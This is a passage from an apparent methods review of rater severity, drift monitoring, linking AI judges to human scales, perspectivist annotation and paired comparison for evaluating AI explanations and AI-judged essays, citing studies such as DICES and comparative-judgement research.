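Donoghue and Sgammato recommend another remedy, which uses second scores from the first year. The analyst takes the explanations that first scored 1 and compares their average new score with the average second score that such explanations received in the first year. If both averages are 1.80, for example, there is no sign of drift. The analyst repeats this for each score category and combines the results. In the simulations, the best version of this test had a false-alarm rate of about 2% under all three sampling plans and detected 79% of real changes on average. The test requires a second rater to have scored some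 of the explanations in the first study, so researchers who expect to repeat a study should collect those scores from the start.

### Placing AI raters on a human scale

Anchors can also link people to AI models. Sachdeva and Boudol used two links of very different strength in their study of hate speech ratings. The stronger link held the human values fixed and relied on 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. Severity here means reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine AI models were less severe than the median human rater.

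The weaker link, between separate human and AI scales, relied on the sentiment question alone. If that question works differently for AI models by 0.5 logits, the whole human scale is misplaced by the same amount. With ten linking questions, one question with that error would move the average by only 0.05 logits, and with 70 comments, one odd comment would move it by a seventieth of its own error.

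The study contains evidence that such faults are common. Sachdeva and Boudol tested all 90 combinations of the ten questions and nine AI models, and in 30 of them the AI model's severity differed significantly from its overall level. Relative to their overall severity, all nine were more likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, and generally less likely to do so on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Linking through one of those questions instead of sentiment could have shifted the scales noticeably.

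More anchors do not guarantee that linked scores are interchangeable. The AI and human scales ordered the comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the distances between the most severe questions were much larger on the AI scale. The link also depends on the prompt, since reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine AI models significantly more severe.

The same design would suit explanations. Researchers could collect many human ratings for a fixed set of them, then use the set to place new raters or AI judges on the human scale. The set would need to contain the same kinds of explanations as the work being compared, since researchers could learn little from 70 short feature labels about an AI judge's severity towards long rationales.

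### An audit of AI essay judges

AI judges also change when their providers update them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much this matters for 12 AI models that each graded 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were written for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The models' average severities spanned 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would not have seen the difference in severity.

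Sunkavalli had registered a test of five version changes before collecting the data. All five shifted the scores significantly.

| Old version | New version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

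The changes have no common direction, even within the Sonnet family, so nobody could have predicted the correction for one update from the previous correction. Sunkavalli accessed the models through one hosting service, whose software may account for some of the changes.

The remedies were exploratory, because Sunkavalli added them after registering the study. The first was a monitor that has the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and compares their scores with a paired t-test. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. A monitor based on agreement with human scores also worked, but less efficiently. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift, and it couldn't show whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

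The second remedy was to calibrate the AI models against anchor essays, which had human scores. Without calibration, the models' typical error on other essays was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average error on ten anchor essays reduced this to 167, and doing so with 100 reduced it to 160. Also matching the spread of the human scores gave 154, which was not clearly better. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted the noise in the anchors.

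Calibration therefore works well for averages and poorly for individual essays. With 100 anchors per version, the false decline of 133 points between the two Sonnet versions shrank to almost nothing on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of trials. But with a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest AI models still misclassified about a quarter of all essays after calibration, judged against the human scores. It wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, whereas before calibration it had wrongly failed 56%.

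Sunkavalli attributes the remaining error to disagreement specific to each judge, which subtracting a constant cannot remove, but this seems to explain only part of it. The published variances imply that the judges' individual reactions to essays, together with random variation, account for roughly a sixth of the squared error that remains after subtracting the average. The rest is a difference between the human scores and what the AI models' scores had in common. It could come from noise in the human scores, since the essays came from practice websites with one published score each, or from a bias that all the AI models share. Averaging several AI judges would not remove either.

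Regression to the mean appears in this study too. The AI models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sorting essays by an imperfect human score would produce this pattern even without any real difference, so Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays with two human scores each, sorted them by the first score and compared the AI models with the second. The pattern remained in two sets, was absent in one and reversed in the other. Where the pattern is real, AI judges are relatively lenient with weak work and harsh on strong work, so adding a single constant to their scores cannot correct both errors.

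### Using anchors with people

The principle of Sunkavalli's monitor applies to human raters, but they need a different sample size and schedule. An AI model that scores each essay in a separate request has no memory of its previous score, so it can score the same 20 essays every week. A person may recognise an explanation and repeat the earlier score. The anchor scores would then look stable while the rater's scores for new explanations drifted.

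To make anchors harder to recognise, researchers can keep a larger bank of them and use different ones each time, mix them unlabelled with new explanations, and leave long gaps before anyone sees the same one again. They can also give raters anchors that are new to them but that other raters have already scored. This measures a change in the whole panel's standard, though it can't show whether any one person has changed.

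Human raters also tire during a session. If all the anchors come at the start, they measure the standards of fresh raters, while most of the other scores come from tired ones. Spreading the anchors through the session avoids this and helps detect gradual change. Such change is more likely in people than in an AI model, which changes on the day of an update.

Human scores are usually noisier as well. In the audit, the difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, or 5% to 10% of the scale. It was this low partly because each score was an average of three. The earlier examples assumed a standard deviation of 1.0 for human scores on a five-point scale, or 25% of the range. At that noise level, a study needs about 31 anchors to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 points, and about 196 for a shift of 0.2 points. A panel can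 split that work among its members, but a study with three raters and 40 explanations can't realistically monitor small changes.

### AI scores as a bridge between human pools

If two human pools share no raters and no explanations, an AI judge that scores both sets can link them only if its average error is the same for each set. Suppose pool 1 gives set X an average of 4.0, pool 2 gives set Y an average of 3.4, and the AI judge gives both sets 3.8. We would conclude that the sets are equally good and that pool 2 is 0.6 points stricter. But if the AI judge overrates set Y by 0.3 points, perhaps because its explanations are longer, then pool 2 is only 0.3 points stricter and set Y is worse than set X. Collecting more scores from the same AI judge would repeat the error.

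The bridge therefore requires an AI judge to be equally strict with both sets, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Sachdeva and Boudol examined 126 combinations of AI model and target group, and in 82 of them the model's severity depended on which group a comment targeted. In Sunkavalli's audit, replacing five separate criteria with one overall score changed severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations for the same essays. These results fit the warning from Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues that automated scores do not adequately connect human raters.

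Uto and Aramaki propose a more careful version. They fit a rater model to the first group's human scores and train a language model to predict the resulting ability estimates from the essays. The language model then predicts abilities for the second group, whose essays answer the same question. Individual predictions are unreliable, so Uto and Aramaki use only the mean and standard deviation of the predictions. They choose A and K so that the second group's own ability estimates have the same mean and standard deviation.

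They tested this on 1,805 student essays scored by 38 crowd workers, using the eight splits described earlier. The typical error in ability averaged 0.34, slightly lower than with linking through ten shared students and much lower than with no link. This result is encouraging because the two groups had no students or raters in common.

The published averages also show that the language model underestimated the gap when the second group was weaker than the first. In those five splits, its estimate was only 54% to 75% of the true gap, compared with 87% to 122% in the three splits where the second group was stronger. The reason is unclear. If the same pattern held for explanations, a bridge trained on last year's explanations could miss between a quarter and almost half of a decline. A new AI system may also write in a style that is absent from the language model's training data.

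AI scores can also fill in for missing human scores. *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (Uto and Ito, 2025) used them this way before estimating ability. One of its three datasets contained answers by 33 language models to 100 writing tasks, so the evidence comes partly from ratings of AI output. In nearly every condition, the method estimated ability more accurately than methods that ignored the missing scores. For the language models, GPT-4o's scores gave good estimates even without any human scores.

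The method can't yet link rater pools, because its statistical model has no term for the rater and so can't separate a strict pool from a poor set of answers. Uto and Ito also acknowledge that they treat the AI graders' scores as certain, which can make the results look too precise. If AI graders supply 80 of 100 scores and add no real information, the reported standard error could be less than half of what it should be. Uto and Ito suggest treating AI graders as separate raters in a many-facet Rasch model, which would at least allow for differences in severity.

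A safer plan is to have both human pools score some of the same explanations and check the AI bridge against those scores. With 30 shared explanations and the same noise as before, the direct estimate of the difference between the pools has a standard error of about 0.18. This check would reveal an error of half a point in the AI bridge, but an error of 0.2 points could easily go unnoticed.

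## When two groups or two tasks do not share a scale

If two rater pools score enough of the same explanations, researchers can measure how much lower one pool scores than the other. They still have to decide whether to remove the difference, because the stricter pool may be right or may be judging something else.

### The premises behind severity correction

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue for correction in general because a rater model can separate an output's quality from the rater's behaviour. The argument applies to two groups of raters only if they judge the same property, they differ only by a constant, and that constant is irrelevant to the study's question. In that case, leaving severity in the scores only favours whichever system happened to get lenient raters.

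The first premise fails if the groups want different things from an explanation. In their review of explainable AI studies, Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a field such as medicine rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. When experts use a chatbot, they want brief answers they can act on, while novices want it to explain the concepts too. An answer that defines all its terms could therefore get a 5 from a novice and a 3 from an expert, even if neither rater is strict or lenient.

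Even when raters judge the same property, the difference between their scores may not be constant. Suppose two raters both give obviously bad explanations a 1, but only one notices subtle errors. They agree on the obviously bad explanations and differ widely on the subtly wrong ones, so a single severity value misdescribes both cases. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, raise a related objection to item response models, which include the many-facet Rasch model. These models put everyone's perceptions on a common scale and treat whatever doesn't fit as error.

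The third premise is about the purpose of the study. Suppose a regulator requires that auditors find a developer's explanations adequate, and auditors consistently score them one point lower than the developer's staff. Adding a point to the auditors' scores could turn a fail into a pass, although their standard is the one that matters. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, explain why distance from the average is a poor reason to correct a rater's scores. That distance is statistical bias if we treat the average as the truth, but it isn't necessarily prejudice. A rater from an affected community may differ from the others because they know more, in which case the average may be the prejudiced judgment.

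### Disagreement as information

These objections belong to a wider position called *perspectivism*. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue that some things have no single correct label, and that majority voting presents the majority's opinion as if it were objective. They consider disagreement valuable knowledge, especially for borderline cases, that researchers usually discard as noise. They apply this to medicine as well as to matters of taste, and cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides.

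Perspectivists distinguish weak from strong perspectivism, but they do not all define them the same way. For Basile and colleagues, the weak version collects many judgments and may then combine them into one label, while the strong version keeps them all when training or testing a system. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses the terms in roughly the same way. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), the weak version already keeps the separate labels, and the strong version also uses the disagreement in training, evaluation and explanation.

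Under either version, some ratings can still be wrong. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. The distinction matters for the cancer slides, where low agreement among pathologists means that the slides are hard to grade, not that every grade is equally good. Fleisig and colleagues recommend ways to find careless raters without removing dissenters, such as checking whether people agree with their own earlier answers, or including items on which nobody could reasonably disagree.

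Measurement specialists can reply that estimating a group difference doesn't delete it. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, present Rasch measurement as a tool for perspectivism, and built their dataset to adjust for differences between annotators. In a rater model, we can split each rater's severity into two parts:

ρ = μ + u,

where μ (mu) is the average severity of the rater's group and u is the rater's own deviation from it. Suppose μ is −0.5 for beginners and +0.5 for experts. On the four-category scale used earlier, an explanation with θ = 1 would then get 2.48 from a typical beginner and 1.88 from a typical expert. Researchers can publish both figures and the gap between them.

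This is a good answer to the charge that rater models silence minorities, as long as researchers publish the gap. It doesn't fully answer the objection from Mishra and colleagues, because the model represents only the differences the analyst thought to include.

### A fluent but false explanation

Suppose beginners reward fluency and experts reward truth. Asked how well four explanations account for a model's behaviour, they give the following scores.

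| | Fluent, false | Clumsy, true | Fluent, true | Clumsy, false | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Experts | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Experts plus one | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The experts' average is one point lower, so they look severe. Adding a point to their scores makes the averages equal but leaves the experts two points below the beginners on the fluent but false explanation and two points above them on the clumsy but true one. If experts alone had scored the false explanation, the correction would have raised its score from 2 to 3 and made a bad explanation look acceptable.

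A perspectivist would report the 5 and the 2 separately. That is clearly better than a plain average, which gives 3.5 to both the fluent but false explanation and the clumsy but true one. But the two scores can't both be correct ratings of how accurately the explanation describes what the AI model did. The beginners' 5 is still worth keeping as evidence that users would believe the false explanation, which is a different problem.

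A more detailed rater model would show that the two groups disagree about this explanation in particular, but it couldn't show which group is right. To determine that, researchers need an outside standard. For instance, they could change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the AI model's output changes.

If the question were whether beginners find the explanation clear, the beginners' scores would answer it directly, and the experts' scores would be irrelevant and need no correction. Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, and urge researchers to choose a point on it openly. For explanations, the choice should depend on the criterion, with users judging clarity and people who can check the AI model judging faithfulness.

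### Testing whether the scale works the same way

*Measurement invariance* means that a scale works the same way whoever uses it and whatever they rate. In a model that includes severity, the rater's group should not help us predict a score once we know the explanation's quality and the rater's severity:

P(score | θ, ρ, group) = P(score | θ, ρ).

This condition holds if the gap between experts and beginners is constant, because ρ absorbs it, but fails if the gap depends on the kind of explanation.

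*Differential rater functioning* is severity that varies with the kind of explanation, the criterion or the group concerned. To test for it, analysts add an interaction term:

log(P_k / P_(k-1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k − β_rm.

Here β_rm is rater r's additional severity towards explanations of kind m. If β is 0.8 for an expert rating fluent explanations, the expert's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are lower by a factor of e^0.8 = 2.2 than their general severity implies. The analyst divides the estimate by its standard error, and results between about −2 and 2 are compatible with chance. With a standard error of 0.3, the result is 2.7, which would be unlikely if the true value were zero.

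To test a whole group, the analyst gives all its members the same β. The standard error must reflect the number of raters as well as the number of ratings, because 1,000 ratings from three experts are weak evidence about experts in general.

Analysts can also estimate a rater's severity separately under two conditions and compare the results. Sachdeva and Boudol tested the effect of question order this way. Reversing the order made four AI models significantly more severe, reducing their odds of giving a higher score by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

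Interaction terms are always relative, so if experts and beginners are the only two groups, "experts are strict with fluent explanations" and "beginners are lenient with them" describe the same data.

A fixed human scale has the same limitation. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine AI models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their ratings of other comments would predict. The comments' scores come from human ratings, so the models may be oversensitive to these comments, or the human annotators may have underrated their hatefulness.

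### Two Rasch analyses of DICES

Real group differences are harder to interpret than the invented ones. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. These are ratings of AI output, not of explanations. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations.

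An analysis published in October 2025 used all 36,400 ratings. Asian raters labelled 39.1% of conversations unsafe, White raters 28.7%, and all other raters combined 33.9%. The researchers fitted a Rasch-type regression with random effects for raters and conversations, and with interactions between race and topic. They report that White raters' log-odds of an "unsafe" rating were 1.05 lower than Asian raters' (p = 0.025).

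In a regression with these interactions, the 1.05 applies only to the baseline topic, gender and sexuality. For any other topic, we have to add the interaction. The interaction for White raters and health was +0.68, so the gap on health conversations shrinks to 0.37. The researchers interpret the +0.68 as a tendency for White raters to detect more problems in health conversations, but by these figures White raters are still below Asian raters.

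The evidence that the gap depends on the topic is weak. Three racial groups and seven topics produce 12 interaction terms, and the researchers report only one with a p-value below 0.05 (0.013). Twelve independent tests would produce at least one such value by chance about 46% of the time. The gap itself is also uncertain despite the many ratings, because there were only 21 Asian and 25 White raters. Its 95% interval on the baseline topic runs from about 0.13 to 1.97 logits.

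*Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, by Niu, Bradley and colleagues, uses a much smaller sample of DICES to compare Rasch analysis with classical methods such as agreement statistics and factor analysis. They randomly selected five raters and 100 conversations, and analysed five safety categories and the overall rating, each scored "no", "unsure" or "yes".

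| Question | Classical result | Rasch result |
|---|---|---|
| Do raters agree? | Average ICC 0.24, from 0.03 for policy violations to 0.62 for politics | Severity ranges over 2.49 logits |
| Is each rater consistent? | Not separated from agreement | Infit 0.89 to 1.16 |
| Do the items measure one thing? | Poor fit for a single factor; three factors suggested | First component covers 27% of residual variance |
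| Does the scale work? | Not tested | "Unsure" is never the most likely answer |

"Severe" here means reluctant to call something harmful, so the most severe rater almost never reported harm. The Rasch analysis is useful, particularly for separating severity from inconsistency and for its finding about "unsure".

Niu and colleagues conclude that the six items do not measure a single property, which would undermine the first premise of severity correction. The conclusion is plausible, since a political endorsement and dangerous advice are different problems, but the Rasch evidence is weaker than they suggest. With six items, 27% of the residual variance corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 1.6, below the threshold of 2 that they cite for a second dimension. They also interpret an average residual correlation of −0.14 as a sign that raters saw some harms as opposites, but residuals from six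 items correlate at about −0.2 on average even when the model is correct. The factor analysis is better evidence, but the overall rating complicates it, because DICES calculates that rating from the other answers.

Niu and colleagues suggest that the raters' differences reflect legitimate views of harm rather than error. Good infit can't establish this, because a person who clicks "no" without reading is also consistent. If Niu and colleagues drew their five raters at random from what they describe as the original pool of 123, there was a 57% chance of including at least one of the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed.

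### Bias, severity or different judgments of harm

The gap between Asian and White raters has at least three possible explanations. One group may need stronger evidence before answering "yes", which would be a difference in severity. The groups may consider different things harmful. Or one group may be making systematic mistakes, which is what "bias" usually implies.

Detection rates can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose experts consider half of the conversations unsafe. A group that labels 60% of the unsafe conversations and 18% of the safe ones as unsafe has a detection rate of 39%. So does a group that labels 45% of the unsafe ones and 33% of the safe ones as unsafe, although it is much worse at telling safe and unsafe conversations apart. Researchers therefore need to report the rates for safe and unsafe conversations separately, and choose a standard for what is unsafe.

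DICES includes labels from safety experts, which differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. If the experts are right, the crowd misses many problems, and the groups with higher detection rates may be more accurate. But the experts helped write the rating guidelines, so their labels partly measure agreement with the developer's policy.

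The choice of standard can change which group looks worst. Mishra and colleagues examined ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). One of their measures tests whether images are more likely to be unsafe, by the chosen standard, with each step up a group's scale. Another tests whether unsafe images get higher scores than safe ones. The Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure when trained experts' labels were the standard, but about as well as others on the second. The Black groups did worst on both measures when the rest of the crowd was the standard.

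Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does. They stress that no statistical method can explain why groups differ, and recommend qualitative research alongside statistical analysis.

The DICES results show at most that the groups labelled the same conversations differently, not whether this reflects bias or legitimately different values. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately avoid calling the differences bias, but acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. It would help to ask raters for their reasons on the conversations where the groups differ most. Their answers could distinguish raters who saw an insult but considered it mild, and so have a different threshold, from raters who lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

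Broad demographic categories may also be the wrong groups to compare. The October 2025 analysis combined Black, Latine and multiracial raters into one group of 58, which could hide differences between them. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies of hate speech in which people's social media use and views on toxic content helped predict their ratings, while gender and education did not. Experience with AI models may matter more than demographics when people rate explanations.

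### Anchoring vignettes

Shared explanations can't solve the problem when people rate their own understanding, as they do on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, because no one can score what another person has understood. Gary King and colleagues proposed a method for this kind of question in a 2004 study of political surveys. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. The researchers also had everyone rate short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less political influence. When they compared each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the imaginary people, the order of the two countries reversed.

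These descriptions are called *anchoring vignettes*. For explanations, a vignette might describe a user named Ben who can predict what an AI system will do in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones. Suppose a beginner and an expert each rate their own understanding and that of three imaginary users.

| | Ana (low) | Ben (middle) | Carla (high) | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
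| Expert | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The beginner and the expert both place themselves between Ben and Carla, so the method treats the beginner's 4 and the expert's 3 as the same level. This requires two assumptions.

*Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. It fails if, for instance, the expert is a point stricter with imaginary users. Ben would then deserve a 3 by the standard the expert applies to their own understanding. That puts the expert level with Ben and below the beginner, a real difference that the method would have hidden.

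*Vignette equivalence* means that everyone reads the vignettes as describing the same level of the same property. It fails if an expert thinks that predicting ordinary cases shows almost no understanding, while a beginner thinks it shows a lot. Suppose both understand the system equally well, use the scale the same way and give themselves a 3. If the beginner gives Ben a 3 and the expert gives him a 2, the method wrongly places the expert higher than the beginner.

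Researchers can partly check the second assumption by comparing how the two groups order the vignettes. If experts put Ana above Ben and beginners put Ben above Ana, the groups probably mean different things by understanding. Matching orders don't prove that they mean the same thing. To check the first assumption, researchers could compare the adjusted ratings with an objective test of what each person understood.

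People can also overestimate their understanding. If a fluent but false explanation convinces beginners that they can predict a system when they can't, vignettes will put their ratings on a common scale but won't correct the mistaken belief.

### Whether a 4 means the same on two tasks

Comparisons between tasks raise similar problems. Suppose the same ten people rate short labels for features inside a model and *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes while working out an answer. The labels average 4.2 and the traces 3.4. The labels may not be better, even though a difference between raters can't explain the gap.

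But having the same raters judge two tasks doesn't by itself put the tasks on one scale. Even if each rater's severity is constant, lower ratings for traces may mean that the traces are worse or that the task is harder, as with the two judges in the Winsteps example. A rater's standard may also change with the task. Someone may accept a four-word label as "sufficiently detailed" but object to a four-page trace that skips one step. If all raters are stricter with traces, a rater model can't distinguish this from lower quality, just as it can't when all raters become stricter over time. Adding raters doesn't help, because the new raters may change their standards in the same way.

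People can apply different standards to the same material depending on what they are asked. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that would amount to one. Raters might likewise be more willing to say that an explanation leaves out a cause than that it breaks a disclosure rule, particularly if they expect someone to be penalised.

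A 4 for a label and a 4 for a trace may measure different properties. Raters usually judge a label by whether it fits the examples that activate the feature. They may judge a trace by whether its steps follow from one another, which can be true even if the model reached its answer another way.

Some weaker comparisons are still possible. Researchers can use the ten raters' scores to check whether the people who are relatively strict with labels are also relatively strict with traces. They can also compare two methods on each task and check whether the same one scores higher on both, because a shared change in standards affects both methods alike.

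Researchers can also have raters score two reference sets for each task, one of deliberately wrong explanations and one of the best explanations available. They can then report where the studied explanations' scores fall between those of the two sets.

| Task | Deliberately wrong | Studied | Best available | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 83% |
| Reasoning traces | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 80% |

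The position is the studied average minus the low reference average, divided by the difference between the two reference averages. If raters are half a point stricter on one task, all three averages fall by half a point and the position stays the same, although the averages may fall by different amounts near the ends of the scale. In this example, using positions nearly eliminates the raw difference of 0.8.

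A label and a trace that both score 4 aren't necessarily equally good. The best available label may describe its feature almost completely, while the best available trace may leave out much of what the model did. A 4 could mean the same thing for both if the scale defined it by an outcome, such as "I could predict the model's behaviour in about eight of ten new cases". But researchers could then test raters' predictions directly instead of asking raters to guess how well they would do.

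## Paired comparisons and prediction tasks as alternatives to rating scales

A rating depends on each rater's private standard, such as how good an explanation must be to earn a 4. Two other formats don't require such a standard. In a *paired comparison*, a rater sees two explanations and chooses the better one. In a *prediction task*, a person uses an explanation to predict what an AI model or one of its features will do, and researchers check the prediction against what happens.

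### How severity cancels

Suppose a rater with severity ρ compares explanations A and B. Severity lowers the rater's impression of both by the same amount, so it drops out of the difference:

(θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B.

The *Bradley-Terry model* treats this difference as the log-odds of preferring A:

log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = θ_A − θ_B.

The next table uses the lenient and severe raters from the earlier Rasch example, with A at 1 logit and B at 0.

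| | Lenient rater (−0.5) | Severe rater (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for A | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| Expected score for B | 1.88 | 1.12 |
| Chance of preferring A | 73% | 73% |

If the severe rater had scored only A and the lenient rater only B, both explanations would have averaged 1.88 and looked equally good. In a paired comparison, both raters favour A with log-odds of 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1. *Rank ordering and paired comparisons* (Bramley and Oates, 2010) gives an example from exams. A severe judge may think two pieces of work both deserve a B and a lenient judge that both deserve an A, but they can still agree on which is better.

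The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the theory behind paired comparisons in the 1920s to measure qualities such as the perceived seriousness of crimes. *Paired comparison methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes how exam researchers in England adopted it in the 1990s. It also shows that distances on the scale add up, so raters don't have to see every pair. If A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. A is therefore 0.98 logits above B and should beat it about 73% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

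### What does not cancel

Only severity that applies equally to both explanations cancels. Suppose a rater likes long explanations, and let L be length in hundreds of words and w the strength of the preference. The log-odds become

θ_A − θ_B + w(L_A − L_B).

If explanation A is better than explanation B by 0.5 logits, a rater with no preference for length chooses A 62% of the time. If B is 100 words longer and the rater's preference for length adds 1 logit per 100 words, the log-odds of choosing A fall to −0.5 and the rater chooses it 38% of the time. When all raters share this preference, collecting more comparisons makes the wrong order look more certain and does not correct it.

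Severity towards one kind of explanation also remains in paired comparisons. An expert who is 0.8 logits stricter with fluent explanations will apply the same 0.8 whenever a fluent explanation is compared with a clumsy one. In the last section's invented example, beginners would still choose the fluent but false explanation over the clumsy but true one, and experts would still choose the true one. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) states that a judge's bias is unimportant as long as judges can see differences in quality based on shared criteria.

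Those criteria can drift too. If raters grow used to brief answers and w falls from 1 to 0 between two years, the order of A and B reverses even though neither explanation has changed.

### A scale without a fixed zero

With paired comparisons, as in the Rasch model, only the differences between estimates are meaningful, so the scale has no fixed zero. The best of ten useless explanations still ranks first, and the ten could receive the same estimates as ten excellent ones.

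The unit of a paired-comparison scale can also differ between groups of raters. A single choice shows which explanation a rater prefers but not by how much, so the model estimates the distance between two explanations from how consistently raters choose one over the other. If careful raters prefer explanation A to B 73% of the time, the estimated distance is 1 logit, but it is only 0.5 logits if careless raters prefer A 62% of the time.

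Two separate rounds therefore produce two unrelated scales, and linking them requires shared explanations, as with ratings. One advantage of comparisons is that if this year's raters compare last year's explanations directly with new ones, any general rise in strictness since last year cancels out. If they prefer the new explanation 40% of the time, the new ones are about 0.4 logits worse by the raters' current criteria.

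Bramley and Oates note that such comparisons assume judges can allow for differences in question difficulty. For explanations, raters would have to allow for a newer model being harder to explain. Even then, it may be unclear how much a fall of 0.4 logits matters. Bramley considers this the most serious practical problem in the studies that compared English exam boards. Those studies didn't relate the scale to ordinary marks, so researchers could not say whether a difference was large enough to move a grade boundary.

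### Reliability and cost

Most evidence on *comparative judgement*, the use of many paired comparisons to build a scale, comes from educational assessment. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 40 explanations, that means 200 comparisons if each comparison counts towards both explanations. They also recommend a minimum separation reliability of 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7.

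Paired comparison is not necessarily less work than marking. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 English essays that one group of examiners had compared and another group of 17 had marked. They checked how well each set of scores predicted the same students' results on a supervised school task and in English literature. The "adjusted" marks are z-scores, which are reasonable here because all 17 examiners marked every essay.

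| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with school task | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| About 13 comparisons, random pairs | 23 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Comparisons took about as long as triple marking but predicted only about as well as double marking. Benton and Gallacher also turned the examiners' marks into artificial comparisons by treating the essay with the higher mark as the winner. The artificial comparisons predicted about as well as the real ones (0.56 and 0.65). Benton and Gallacher conclude that the benefit comes from collecting many judgments and adjusting for differences between examiners, and that putting two essays side by side doesn't improve judgment.

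With fewer than 130 students, differences of a few hundredths between correlations could be due to chance, and the marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire. But the conclusion is plausible, and it means that researchers who already have ratings from overlapping raters may gain little by switching.

Comparisons could save less time with explanations than with essays. Each comparison took the examiners 3.5 minutes, half as long as marking one essay with a detailed scheme. But answering a single five-point question about an explanation takes little longer than reading it, so comparing two explanations could take longer than rating one. Comparisons are more attractive when both explanations concern the same feature, because the rater only has to study the evidence about that feature once.

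Comparisons were no more likely than marks to favour long essays. But the judges were experienced markers of that exam, and crowd workers comparing AI explanations may rely more on length.

### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive comparative judgement uses the results so far to choose the next pairs, usually matching items with similar estimates because comparing them is more informative. Reported reliabilities are often very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt, for example, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce values above 0.8 even from random data.

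Suppose four explanations are equally good and raters choose between them by tossing a coin. In the first round, A beats C and B beats D. An adaptive scheme then pairs the winners, A and B, and the losers, C and D. Whoever wins these comparisons, the results will fit a consistent ranking, even though every choice was random. If the second round had paired A with D and B with C, D might have beaten A and C might have beaten B. The results would then form a circle (A beats C, C beats B, B beats D, D beats A), which is a sign that there may be no real order.

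The essay data show the same problem. Adaptive comparisons of the 150 essays had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, yet the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results slightly less well. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that adaptive schemes can also bias the estimates and may change the order of items. It adds that Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive and that No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme. Researchers comparing explanations would do better to draw pairs at random and check reliability by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the two groups' scales.

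### Prediction tasks with vision models

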